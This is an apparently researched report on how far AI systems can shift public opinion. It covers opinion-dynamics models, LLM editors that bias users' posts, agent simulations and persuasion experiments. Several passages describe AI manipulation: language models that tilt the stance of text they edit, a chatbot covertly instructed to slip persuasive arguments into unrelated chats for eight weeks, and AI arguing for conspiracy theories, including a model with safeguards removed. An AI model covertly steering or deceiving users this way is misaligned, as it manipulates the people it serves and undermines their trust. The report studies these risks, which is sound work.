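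With stubborn neutrals, a person who starts at 0 stays there, which rules out consensus at +1. A person who starts below 0, gives the AI a weight of 0.1 and listens to nobody else moves towards 0 but never passes it. Other people can move someone past 0, because opinions in the stepwise model can jump over it. If three people at +1 and one at -1 listen equally to one another, all four are at +0.5 after one step, and an AI at +1 can then move them the rest of the way. If resistance really peaks at an established norm, an AI with a weight of only 0.1 can, on its own, bring opponents to the norm but not to its own position.

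Immovable opponents also hold back the people who listen to them. Suppose a share h of a large population sits at exactly -1, and everyone else gives the AI a weight of 0.1 and divides the remaining 0.9 equally among the whole population. The moderates then settle at

(0.1 - 0.9h) / (0.1 + 0.9h)

The moderates end at 0.98 with one immovable opponent in a thousand people, at 0.83 with one in a hundred, and at 0.05 with one in ten. With one in nine, they end at 0, even though each moderate gives the AI a hundred times as much weight as any single person in a population of 900. As in the models without AI, the moderates' susceptibility affects only how fast they reach their final opinion.

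A rival AI at -1 has the same effect as immovable opponents. If everyone gives 0.1 to the AI at +1 and 0.05 to the one at -1, they end up agreeing at +0.33, a third of the way from neutrality to full support. If people use different AIs, they disagree permanently. For example, if each person in two opposing camps gives 0.1 to their own side's AI, 0.8 to their own camp and 0.1 to the other camp, the camps settle at +0.33 and -0.33. Opinions may also never settle. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010) describes a related model in which stubborn agents with competing opinions keep everyone else's opinions fluctuating indefinitely.

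All of this assumes that people listen to an AI however far its position is from their own. In a bounded-confidence model, people ignore opinions beyond a fixed distance from their own, so an AI at +1 can be too extreme to influence them. With a limit of 0.5, for example, it has no direct influence on anyone below 0.5. *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (2023), an early simulation study of this kind, found that final opinions varied less when the language model's position was close to the population's starting average.

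### An AI that edits what people say

An AI system can also influence a discussion without taking part in it. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered to improve its users' posts with a language model. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, examined how such editing affects the opinions in a text. They took human-written arguments and tweets on 13 contested topics and had nine language models turn the arguments into posts and improve the tweets. They instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. For each topic, a set of five classifiers scored the original and the edited text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

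The edits shifted opinions in a consistent direction on most topics. When editing tweets, Google's Gemma-3-12b moved opinions towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B turned a feminist's wry tweet, which scored 0.70, into a proud declaration that scored 0.97. Some edits reversed the author's position. Ministral-3-8B took a sarcastic tweet about cracking ice, with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, and rewrote it as an earnest warning about the climate.

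| Topic | Model | "Against" became "in favour" | "In favour" became "against" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | Gemma-3-12b | 61% | 0.4% |
| | gpt-5.6-luna | 19% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | Gemma-3-12b | 57% | 6% |
| | gpt-5.6-luna | 15% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | Gemma-3-12b | 0.3% | 22% |
| | gpt-5.6-luna | 1.6% | 11% |
| Atheism | Gemma-3-12b | 1.3% | 19% |
| | gpt-5.6-luna | 3.6% | 1.5% |

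Tsirtsis and colleagues left these reversals out of their main estimates, because few people would publish a post that contradicts their own view. The biases remained after this exclusion, and were moderately correlated (r = 0.41) with the opinions the models expressed when asked directly. Atheism was an exception, because the models' direct answers were favourable to it but their edits still tended to shift tweets against it. Testing a model's stated opinions can therefore fail to show how its edits will shift a text.

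The scores measure how confident the classifiers are that a text is in favour, so a more plainly worded post gets a more extreme score even if its author's view is no stronger. But clearer wording would push scores on both sides towards the extremes, so it cannot explain a shift in one direction. The classifiers also make mistakes, with 87% accuracy on the tweets and 90% on the arguments. No human users took part, so it is unknown how many would have accepted the edits.

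### How a small bias grows

To study the effect on a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues added the editor to the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people stay anchored to their first opinions. Their scale runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the midpoint. Let a be the anchoring weight (they call it λ, the usual symbol for susceptibility in this model) and m the share of the original opinion that survives editing:

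edited opinion = m × original opinion + (1 - m) × AI's position

new opinion = a × first opinion + (1 - a) × weighted average of edited opinions

The AI's position is the point on the scale that editing leaves unchanged. Editing moves every other opinion toward that point. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and never changes their mind. In this version of the model, an editor that replaces 20% of every opinion has exactly the same effect as a fixed source with an influence weight of 0.2.

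If the AI edited everyone's first opinion once and nobody influenced anyone, the average would change by (1 - m) times the distance between the AI's position and the average first opinion. This is the one-off bias. In a network the effect accumulates, because readers absorb the edited posts, write posts of their own that are already closer to the AI's position, and have those edited as well. If everyone has the same anchoring weight and the same total influence on others, the final shift in the average is the one-off bias multiplied by

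(1 - a) / (a + (1 - a)(1 - m))

Suppose a is 0.3, m is 0.8, the average first opinion is 0.4 and the AI's position is 1. The one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The multiplier is 0.7/0.44, or 1.59, so the average eventually rises by 0.19. It reaches 0.48 after one step, 0.53 after two and 0.56 after three, and settles near 0.59. On the scale from -1 to +1, the average moves from -0.2 to about +0.18. A majority that was mildly against may have become mildly in favour, which could decide a referendum, but the average is still far from the extreme.

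Anchoring sets the limit. With the same editor, the results are as follows.

| Anchoring weight a | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 5.00 | 3.21 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Final average (0 to 1 scale) | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

When the anchoring weight a is above 0.44, the network weakens the bias instead of amplifying it. Only people with no anchoring at all end up at the AI's position, however strongly the AI edits posts. Even if it completely replaced every post (m = 0), people with a = 0.3 would settle at an average of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.82.

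Real editing is not linear, so Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations with the transformations they had measured for Gemma-3-12b. They used a network of about 81,000 Twitter users and 1.8 million connections, split the users into a group leaning for and a group leaning against, and let the AI edit the posts of a fixed fraction of them. On abortion, the population initially leaned against and stayed there without AI. The more users had their posts edited, the further the average moved in favour. With 60% of users adopting the AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

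That figure is a ratio, so it can be large even when the shift is small. In the linear model the multiplier is always below (1 - a)/a, which is 2.3 for an anchoring weight of 0.3 and 9 for a weight of 0.1. It approaches this limit only when editing is very light, and then the one-off bias is small too. The simulated shifts were largest when people were weakly anchored, the two sides were nearly equal in number, and the AI favoured the smaller side. In some runs the average opinion settled but individual opinions never stopped changing.

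An appendix to the paper comes closer to opinion-dependent susceptibility. In it, people become less anchored to their first opinion as the opinions around them move away from it, and less likely to use the AI as their current opinion moves away from the midpoint. The average opinion moved further in the direction of the AI's bias when AI use fell more steeply with strong opinions, and less far when anchoring weakened more easily. Both results run opposite to what the main simulations would suggest, since weaker anchoring and wider AI use produced larger shifts there. Once anchoring and AI use vary over time, even the direction of their effects is hard to predict by intuition.

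The editing model does not require anyone to be trying to persuade. Tsirtsis and colleagues found biases in language models that were instructed to preserve the user's meaning. Their audit of a Grok feature on X indicates that a platform can change such biases through the instructions it gives the model.

### An AI oracle that reports the average

Many people ask chatbots what to think, even when nobody has set the chatbot up to argue for a side. Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, represents such an AI as an oracle that collects a community's opinions and reports their average. The 500 simulated people start with opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1. At each step, they average opinions as in the ordinary bounded-confidence model, then mix in the oracle's answer with a weight between 0.01 and 0.32.

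When everyone consulted the oracle regardless of its answer, all opinions converged on a common value of about 0.5, the middle of the scale, even with a weight of 0.01. Without the oracle, the same population often split into clusters that ignored one another. The oracle prevents this because its answer always lies between the lowest and highest opinions, so it keeps pulling both inwards until they meet.

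When people considered the oracle's answer only if it was close to their own view, the clusters usually survived. Occasionally, the clusters slowly merged into one when people gave the oracle little weight and listened to others whose views differed widely from their own. Whether an oracle unites a population therefore depends on whether people accept answers far from their own views.

Rodrigo also gave some people access to the truth, fixed at 0.8. When everyone had access, they all reached 0.8, but a heavily weighted oracle slowed them down, because they first gathered at the average and then drifted to the truth together. When only 5% had access, they could form a separate cluster without bringing the rest with them. When everybody consulted the oracle and gave it enough weight, the whole community reached 0.8.

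The "truth" in the model, 0.8, is a fixed value that some people mix into their opinions at every step, and the equations would work the same way if that value were false. If a propagandist at 1 replaced it and 5% of people listened, a neutral oracle that everyone trusted would carry the propagandist's position to the other 95%. This route to an extreme requires that nobody is anchored and that no source pulls the other way. Rodrigo presents the model as a deliberately simple way to generate hypotheses for experiments.

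### Populations made of language models

A newer kind of simulation replaces the equations with language models that play members of the public and read one another's posts. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, gave 200 such agents profiles based on real Reddit users, including how consistent each user's stance had been. They then added 80 AI advocates that argued against the majority for 50 rounds.

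| Topic | AI advocates argued | On the advocates' side without them | On the advocates' side with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | in favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The advocates made up more than a quarter of all participants but did not win over a majority on any topic. He and colleagues attribute the differences to the strength of the existing consensus, which they call weak on capitalism and strong on feminism. But in the runs without advocates, 89% ended in favour of capitalism and only 80% in favour of feminism, so the size of the majority does not explain the pattern.

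On abortion, they also varied the number of advocates and how long they stayed. Five or 20 advocates had no detectable effect, but 40 did. In a smaller population of 50, however, a single advocate whose posts everyone saw raised opposition from 10% to 43%, which suggests that exposure matters more than the number of advocates. When the advocates left after 10 rounds, opinions mostly returned to where they would have been without the campaign. He and colleagues report conflicting results for advocates who left after 30 rounds. They write in one place that the result matched that of the full 50-round campaign, and in another that opposition stayed 5.5 points higher, less than half of the full campaign's 12.5. They call their results illustrative.

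*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) offers a theory of such thresholds. Each agent there holds one of two opinions and tends to follow the majority, while some stubborn agents never change. If m is now the share of ordinary agents on one side minus the share on the other, it settles where

m = tanh[β(M + h)]

Here M is the same difference counted over all agents, including stubborn ones, β measures how strongly agents conform, and h is any built-in preference for one opinion. A majority opposed to the stubborn agents can persist until the ratio of stubborn to ordinary agents passes a critical value, when it collapses. With β at 1.5 and no built-in preference, the equation gives a critical ratio of about one stubborn agent for every ten ordinary ones. In an averaging model, a single fixed source is always enough, given time, but where agents conform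 to a majority, a small campaign can fail permanently and a slightly larger one can succeed.

Advocates may also face opponents. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) sets two campaign agents with limited budgets against each other. In one run with 30 ordinary agents, the population wrote 1,020 opinions and the campaigns wrote at most 50 messages. Nearly everything an agent reads in such a simulation therefore comes from other copies of a language model. If that model tends to drift towards a particular view, the drift could outweigh the campaigns.

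### Why these simulations are weak evidence about people

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, found such a drift. They had six language models play Korean citizens who discussed policy questions in groups of six. In the main model, between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides over three rounds, which looked like persuasion. But when they reran the discussions so that agents could not see one another's contributions, the groups in five of the six models ended in nearly the same place, so much of the apparent persuasion did not come from what other agents said.

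The agents were also too alike. Two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same pair of answers to the original questionnaires 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real respondents. In the mathematical models, the outcome depends on unusual and immovable people, and a population with so little variety lacks them.

Jang and colleagues compared a simulated discussion with a real one from 2017, in which a panel of South Korean citizens spent three days deliberating on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for finishing them was 59.3% before the session and 59.2% after it. Agents built from the records of real survey respondents shifted by up to 18 points in the simulated discussion, and in all six models a majority ended up against finishing the reactors. The simulated discussion was shorter and had no experts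 or moderators. But the agents' opinions already differed from the panel's before it began, with support ranging from 29% to 89% depending on the model, compared with 57% in the panel.

The wording of a researcher's prompt can also determine how firmly the agents are anchored. When Jang and colleagues added one line restating an agent's starting position, far fewer agents changed sides. Anchoring largely decides whether a population can reach an extreme, so a simulation whose anchoring depends on a single line of text cannot settle whether people would reach one.

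Other comparisons suggest that simulations produce too much agreement. In *DEBATE* (2025), a benchmark that compares role-playing agents with human groups, the private opinions of agents based on Llama-3.1-8B converged more than three times as strongly as those of people (-0.34 against -0.10, where a more negative number means more convergence). People were more likely to stay at the extremes. Additional training on human data brought the agents much closer to human behaviour. For publicly expressed opinions, a DeGroot model, which averages opinions, converged more strongly (-0.37) than the agents (-0.18) or people (-0.08), even though it was fitted to the data. Both the DeGroot model and the agents therefore overstated how readily people come to agree. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), another simulation with Llama models, explicitly warns against treating its results as evidence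 about human behaviour.

Experiments that mix real people with AI agents avoid part of this problem. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) placed participants on a grid of 25 positions and had them choose and revise statements on a polarising topic over eight rounds. Networks that were half human and half AI ended up less polarised than all-human or all-AI networks. Gaubert and colleagues consider the findings too preliminary to generalise, and the AI agents were ordinary participants, not advocates for an extreme.

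People may also give an AI less weight once they recognise it as one. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants were less willing to adopt a partner's expression when they thought the partner was an AI, and more willing when the expression was close to what the group already used. The experiment concerned shared wording, not political opinions. If the same holds for opinions, an AI that argues openly for +1 in a moderate population would be at a disadvantage, both because people would recognise it as an AI and because its position would be far from theirs. The constant weight of 0.1 in the fixed-source calculation would then be too high.

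## How far do AI systems move people's opinions, in experiments and in ordinary use?

One conversation with an AI that argues for a position on a policy question moves people's opinions by roughly 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale. In the best follow-up data, more than half of that shift had disappeared a month later. When an AI spent eight weeks slipping its arguments into conversations about other things, opinions shifted about a tenth as much as after one open attempt to persuade.

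Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments. Researchers pay people to rate their agreement with a statement, chat with an AI, and then rate their agreement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards. A shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale equals 0.2 on the scale from -1 to +1. Some studies report effects in standard deviations instead, so an effect of 0.36 means the average opinion moved by about a third of the typical spread of opinions.

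### One conversation about a policy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a set position. Participants earned their fee after two exchanges and could then leave, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

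GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points among participants who conversed with it and 7 points among those who only read a 200-word message it wrote. For GPT-4.5, the figures were about 10.5 and 7. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive exchanges on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

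Larger models were more persuasive, but training mattered more than size. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that probably had the same size but different later training moved opinions by 11.8 and 8.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues built a system that generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the weaker GPT-4o. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average.

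The most effective of eight strategies was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuasion, appealing to the listener's own moral values and "deep canvassing", did worse than the basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

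Across strategies, the number of claims correlated with persuasion at 0.76, but this estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Claims also became less accurate under the methods that made models more persuasive. David Rand, a co-author of the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than truth. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to give dozens of supporting facts runs out of true ones.

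### Voters and candidates

People's opinions of well-known politicians moved much less. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. They write that a realistic estimate for political advertising is a shift in vote choice of less than one percentage point, although a vote choice and a rating out of 100 are not directly comparable.

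Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The effects exceeded 10 points, perhaps because voters knew less about the measure than about Trump and Harris. In the election experiments, which also covered Canada and Poland, chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policies than when they discussed a candidate's personality. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

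Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that seven leading models shifted attitudes on two issues more than standard campaign advertisements did. The models had much larger effects when they argued for a policy, which was the Democratic position, than when they argued against it. An average over both directions can therefore hide a difference that would matter in a one-sided campaign.

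### AI against human persuaders

A meta-analysis of seven early studies, from 2023 to 2025, found that AI and people were about equally persuasive on average, though results varied widely between studies (described in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared newer AI systems with much stronger human opponents.

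The first study used ten British policy positions. The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they picked the positions they expected to argue best. A separate group of persuaders was made up of the best performers among 1,154 ordinary people in a four-round persuasion tournament. The most persuasive people in each group won large cash prizes. The last row of the table comes from a second study, in which debaters trained against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place.

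| Human persuaders | Their average effect, in points out of 100 | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of the persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI had produced 294 words almost at once. Under the limit, the estimated difference in persuasion was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. This supports the idea that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information. But the limit reduced the length, the speed and the number of claims together, so the result cannot show whether people responded to the facts or were partly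 impressed by a long, instant answer.

The advantage extended to behaviour in another study, where AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. All the persuaders had to type, which suits a language model better than canvassers who usually talk to people in person.

### For and against conspiracy theories

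To act as the models' fixed source at +1, an AI must be able to argue effectively for whatever position its operator chooses, including a false one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. In the first study, the average starting rating was 55. A fact-checking system classified 91% of the theories as false.

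| | GPT-4o with safeguards removed | Standard GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 |
| Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Change in belief when the AI argued against it | -12.1 | -12.9 |
| Claims rated false when it argued for the theory | 26.5% | 22.8% |
| Claims rated false when it argued against it | 11.8% | 4.5% |

The difference in effect between arguing for a theory and arguing against it was not statistically significant in either study. The standard model promoted the theories despite its safeguards. Participants also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it argued for the theory. Persuasiveness therefore does not by itself favour the truth, although instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments made it much less effective at promoting a theory.

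The distributions of belief change did differ. In the first study, the AI moved belief at least 40 points in the direction it argued for 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Arguments for a theory more often produced small increases in belief.

In the models' terms, one conversation in the first study moved average belief about 30% of the way to full belief, or 22% of the way to full disbelief. Both figures are well above the influence weight of 0.1 that the earlier calculations gave a fixed source at each step. But the participants had picked a topic they were unsure about, so the figures may not hold for committed believers or sceptics. The figures also come from a single conversation that people had agreed to have, whereas the calculations assume that the influence continues indefinitely.

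### How long the shifts last

In the first study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on candidate preferences remained after a month.

Conspiracy beliefs may change more durably. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, 2,190 people talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and their belief in it fell by 20%. The effect lasted at least two months, according to the study's abstract, as quoted in *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese commentary on research into AI persuasion.

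A pilot by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, provides the most detailed record of how a persuasive effect fades. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which had secret instructions to argue to half of them that social media benefits mental health and gave the rest a balanced account.

| Time after the first measurement | Shift towards the AI's position, in standard deviations |
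|---|---|
| First measurement, during the pilot | 0.17 |
| 3 weeks | 0.10 |
| 5 to 8 weeks | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| About 9 weeks | 0.03, not distinguishable from zero |

This pattern fits the anchoring in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, but the pilot cannot show why opinions drifted back. People may have forgotten the arguments or heard other arguments from friends and the news.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

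In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it tries to influence them without telling them. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and image functions, and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of the 4,423 people who enrolled, 3,160 took part in the experiment. The sample was somewhat more Democratic and more politically engaged than the electorate.

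Participants first used the platform for four weeks to get used to it. Velez and colleagues then randomly assigned them to three groups for eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026.

- 1,422 people used a chatbot that covertly argued against their earlier view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot, as a control group.
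- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one overt conversation at the end in which an AI argued against their view.

The covert chatbot had instructions to raise basic income only when a conversation already touched on a related topic, such as jobs, money or taxes, and to add just one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation. Every participant received four dollars for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. The default model was DeepSeek V3.2, and participants could switch to Claude Sonnet 5.

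Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. American politicians give it little attention, and it has had supporters in both parties. It also comes up naturally in conversations about work and money. To measure opinions, they asked three questions at the end, each on a five-point scale, and 2,566 people answered.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
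|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passage on basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert effect was only just statistically significant, with a 95% interval from almost exactly 0 to 0.069, and the one-point shift in the hypothetical vote could easily be due to chance. The overt conversation moved opinions by the equivalent of 12 points out of 100, similar to the shifts in the survey experiments, so unusually stubborn participants or an insensitive measure do not explain the small covert effect.

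The models were persuasive in a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people. A single conversation with DeepSeek V3.2 shifted opinions on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations, and one with Claude Sonnet 5 shifted them by 0.82.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinions by about 0.025 on the scale from -1 to +1. People who already opposed the AI's side were more than 1 point away from the end of the scale it argued for, so this shift closed less than 2.5% of the gap. One step with an influence weight of 0.1 and full susceptibility would have closed 10%.

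### Why the covert arguments had so little effect

Many people never encountered the arguments. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see basic income mentioned at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% had seen a mention. The topic came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and in some of those the AI did not argue its assigned side. Over eight weeks, the AI argued against the average person's view in about 1.2 conversations.

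AI systems would have even fewer chances to persuade people on most other political topics. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Velez and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which found that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, were about elections or voting.

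Low exposure explains only part of the tenfold difference. Roughly half of participants received the intended argument because of the experiment. If the whole effect came from them, they moved by 0.068 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of an overt conversation.

Timing accounts for some of the rest. The overt group answered the questions immediately after the conversation, while people in the covert group might have encountered an argument weeks earlier. Among participants whose conversations offered an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who received the argument was 0.14. This comparison is less reliable because it depends on what people happened to discuss, but it fits the fading in the pilot. The covert arguments' shortness is probably another reason, since two sentences in an answer about household budgeting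 cannot contain the dense information that makes overt conversations persuasive.

More exposure to AI persuasion did not measurably produce more opinion change. Velez and colleagues used each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how often the AI would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the first group's opinions did not move measurably further. The seven weekly surveys also showed no build-up of opinion change over time.

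Repetition may still have an effect, because the two groups differed by only about one conversation. If every persuasive conversation had contributed equally, the group with more openings would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more, which the experiment was too small to detect. The extra exposure available in ordinary use did not make a large difference, but we can't infer from this what dozens of arguments would do.

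An operator could tell the AI to argue more often or more forcefully, but that would make the campaign easier to notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, though they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages.

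### Getting people to talk to a persuasive AI

Overt persuasion has a larger effect, but people must agree to the conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. They conclude that campaigns can currently scale up traditional methods much more easily than AI conversations, but that the risk from chatbots will probably grow as more people use them.

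Few people accept an invitation to talk politics with an AI. According to 虎嗅网, researchers at Yale used Facebook ads to offer people a dollar to do so. The ads reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them held a conversation of at least two turns.

Campaigns met the same problem in the 2026 midterm elections. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that some used AI agents that could hold thousands of text conversations with voters a day. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 12 points, as in an overt experiment, the average opinion among targeted voters would have shifted by only 0.2 points out of 100.

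Tadepalli concludes that AI persuasion has not worked outside experiments. One of his arguments is that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements in those elections, yet Democrats beat their polls in key races by about four points. This is a weak test, because most of that money went to one-way advertisements, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect. The low response rates are better evidence, because they directly measure whether people respond at all, which survey experiments do not test.

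### Limits of the field experiment

The experiment by Velez and colleagues may overstate how far covert persuasion can move opinions. They chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, paid people to use the chatbot regularly and added features that steered conversations towards economics. They expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election.

Other features could make the estimate too low. The AI's instructions were deliberately mild, and Velez and colleagues did not train the models to be more persuasive, which a company could do. They also did not feed the chatbot biased sources. Participants had used it for only four weeks beforehand, and they knew the study might expose them to persuasive information. The experiment also did not measure how long the effects on basic income last, because Velez and colleagues cancelled a second survey when the first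 showed such a small effect.

For the question of consensus at an extreme, the experiment's most important limit is that the AI did not argue in the same direction with everyone. In the covert group, it argued against basic income with the 855 people who supported it and for it with the 468 who opposed it. The direction was random for the 99 who were neutral. A positive effect therefore means that people moved away from their own side, with supporters and opponents moving in opposite directions.

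A one-sided campaign would argue for basic income with everyone, including people who already support it. To bring a population to +1, it would have to make these supporters more extreme as well as win over opponents, but no participant who already had a view heard arguments for their own side. In the US election experiment, some people did talk with a chatbot that supported their preferred candidate, and their support strengthened only slightly, according to Nature Asia.

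## Are people with extreme views more or less open to an AI's arguments?

People with extreme views seem to be somewhat less open to an AI's arguments than people near the middle, but not closed to them. Three experiments allow a comparison of how much of the distance to the AI's position each group covered. People near the end of the scale covered about half as large a share as people near the middle in one experiment, and about a third as large a share in another. The remaining experiment showed little difference. On average, AI systems moved even the most extreme participants, which does not fit the models in which susceptibility falls to zero at an extreme.

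The assumption that strong views resist persuasion has a long history outside the models. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a paper on how people and chatbots influence each other, sums up decades of research as showing that beliefs tied to identity or morality resist persuasion far more than weakly held ones. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, note that corrections of conspiracy theories often have little or no effect on highly committed believers. But extremity and commitment are different. A person can hold a moderate position firmly, or choose the most extreme answer in a survey without caring much about the topic.

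### Dividing the change by the gap

In the models, three numbers determine how far an AI moves a person in one step:

change in opinion = susceptibility × influence weight × gap

The gap is the distance between a person's opinion and the position the AI argues for. Suppose an AI argues for +1 and talks to an opponent at -0.8 and a mild supporter at 0.4. The opponent moves by 0.18, which is 10% of their gap of 1.8, and the supporter moves by 0.12, which is 20% of their gap of 0.6. If both gave the AI the same weight, the opponent was half as susceptible, even though they moved further.

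The share of the gap that a person covers is susceptibility multiplied by influence weight. An experiment measures this product, so it cannot separate the two. If people with extreme views give an AI less attention or trust, they will look less susceptible even if they aren't.

The next table shows the change in opinion that each susceptibility function predicts when an AI argues for +1 and everyone gives it a weight of 0.1.

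| Starting opinion | -1 | -0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant full susceptibility | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Stubborn positives | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Stubborn neutrals | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Stubborn extremists | 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Even if extremists are stubborn, an opponent at -0.5 moves slightly further than a neutral person. The stubborn-extremism prediction differs clearly from the others only for opponents close to -1. A finding that opponents moved more than average is therefore weak evidence for or against stubborn extremism unless those opponents were close to -1.

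In British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, AI systems moved opinions by 9.4 points out of 100 on average, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position. For the combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the figures were 15.9 and 26.5. If the average participant started at 50 and the average opponent at 25 (hypothetical starting points), the AI systems moved both groups about 20% of the way towards 100, and the most persuasive combination moved both about a third of the way. These results would fit constant susceptibility, but they are weak evidence for it because an average over all opponents does not show whether people at 5 moved as readily as people at 40.

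### Ways to get the comparison wrong

A person who starts at 100, the top of the scale, cannot move any higher, so arguments for their own side seem to have no effect on them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reduced this problem in their first set of conversations by choosing ten issues with moderate public support.

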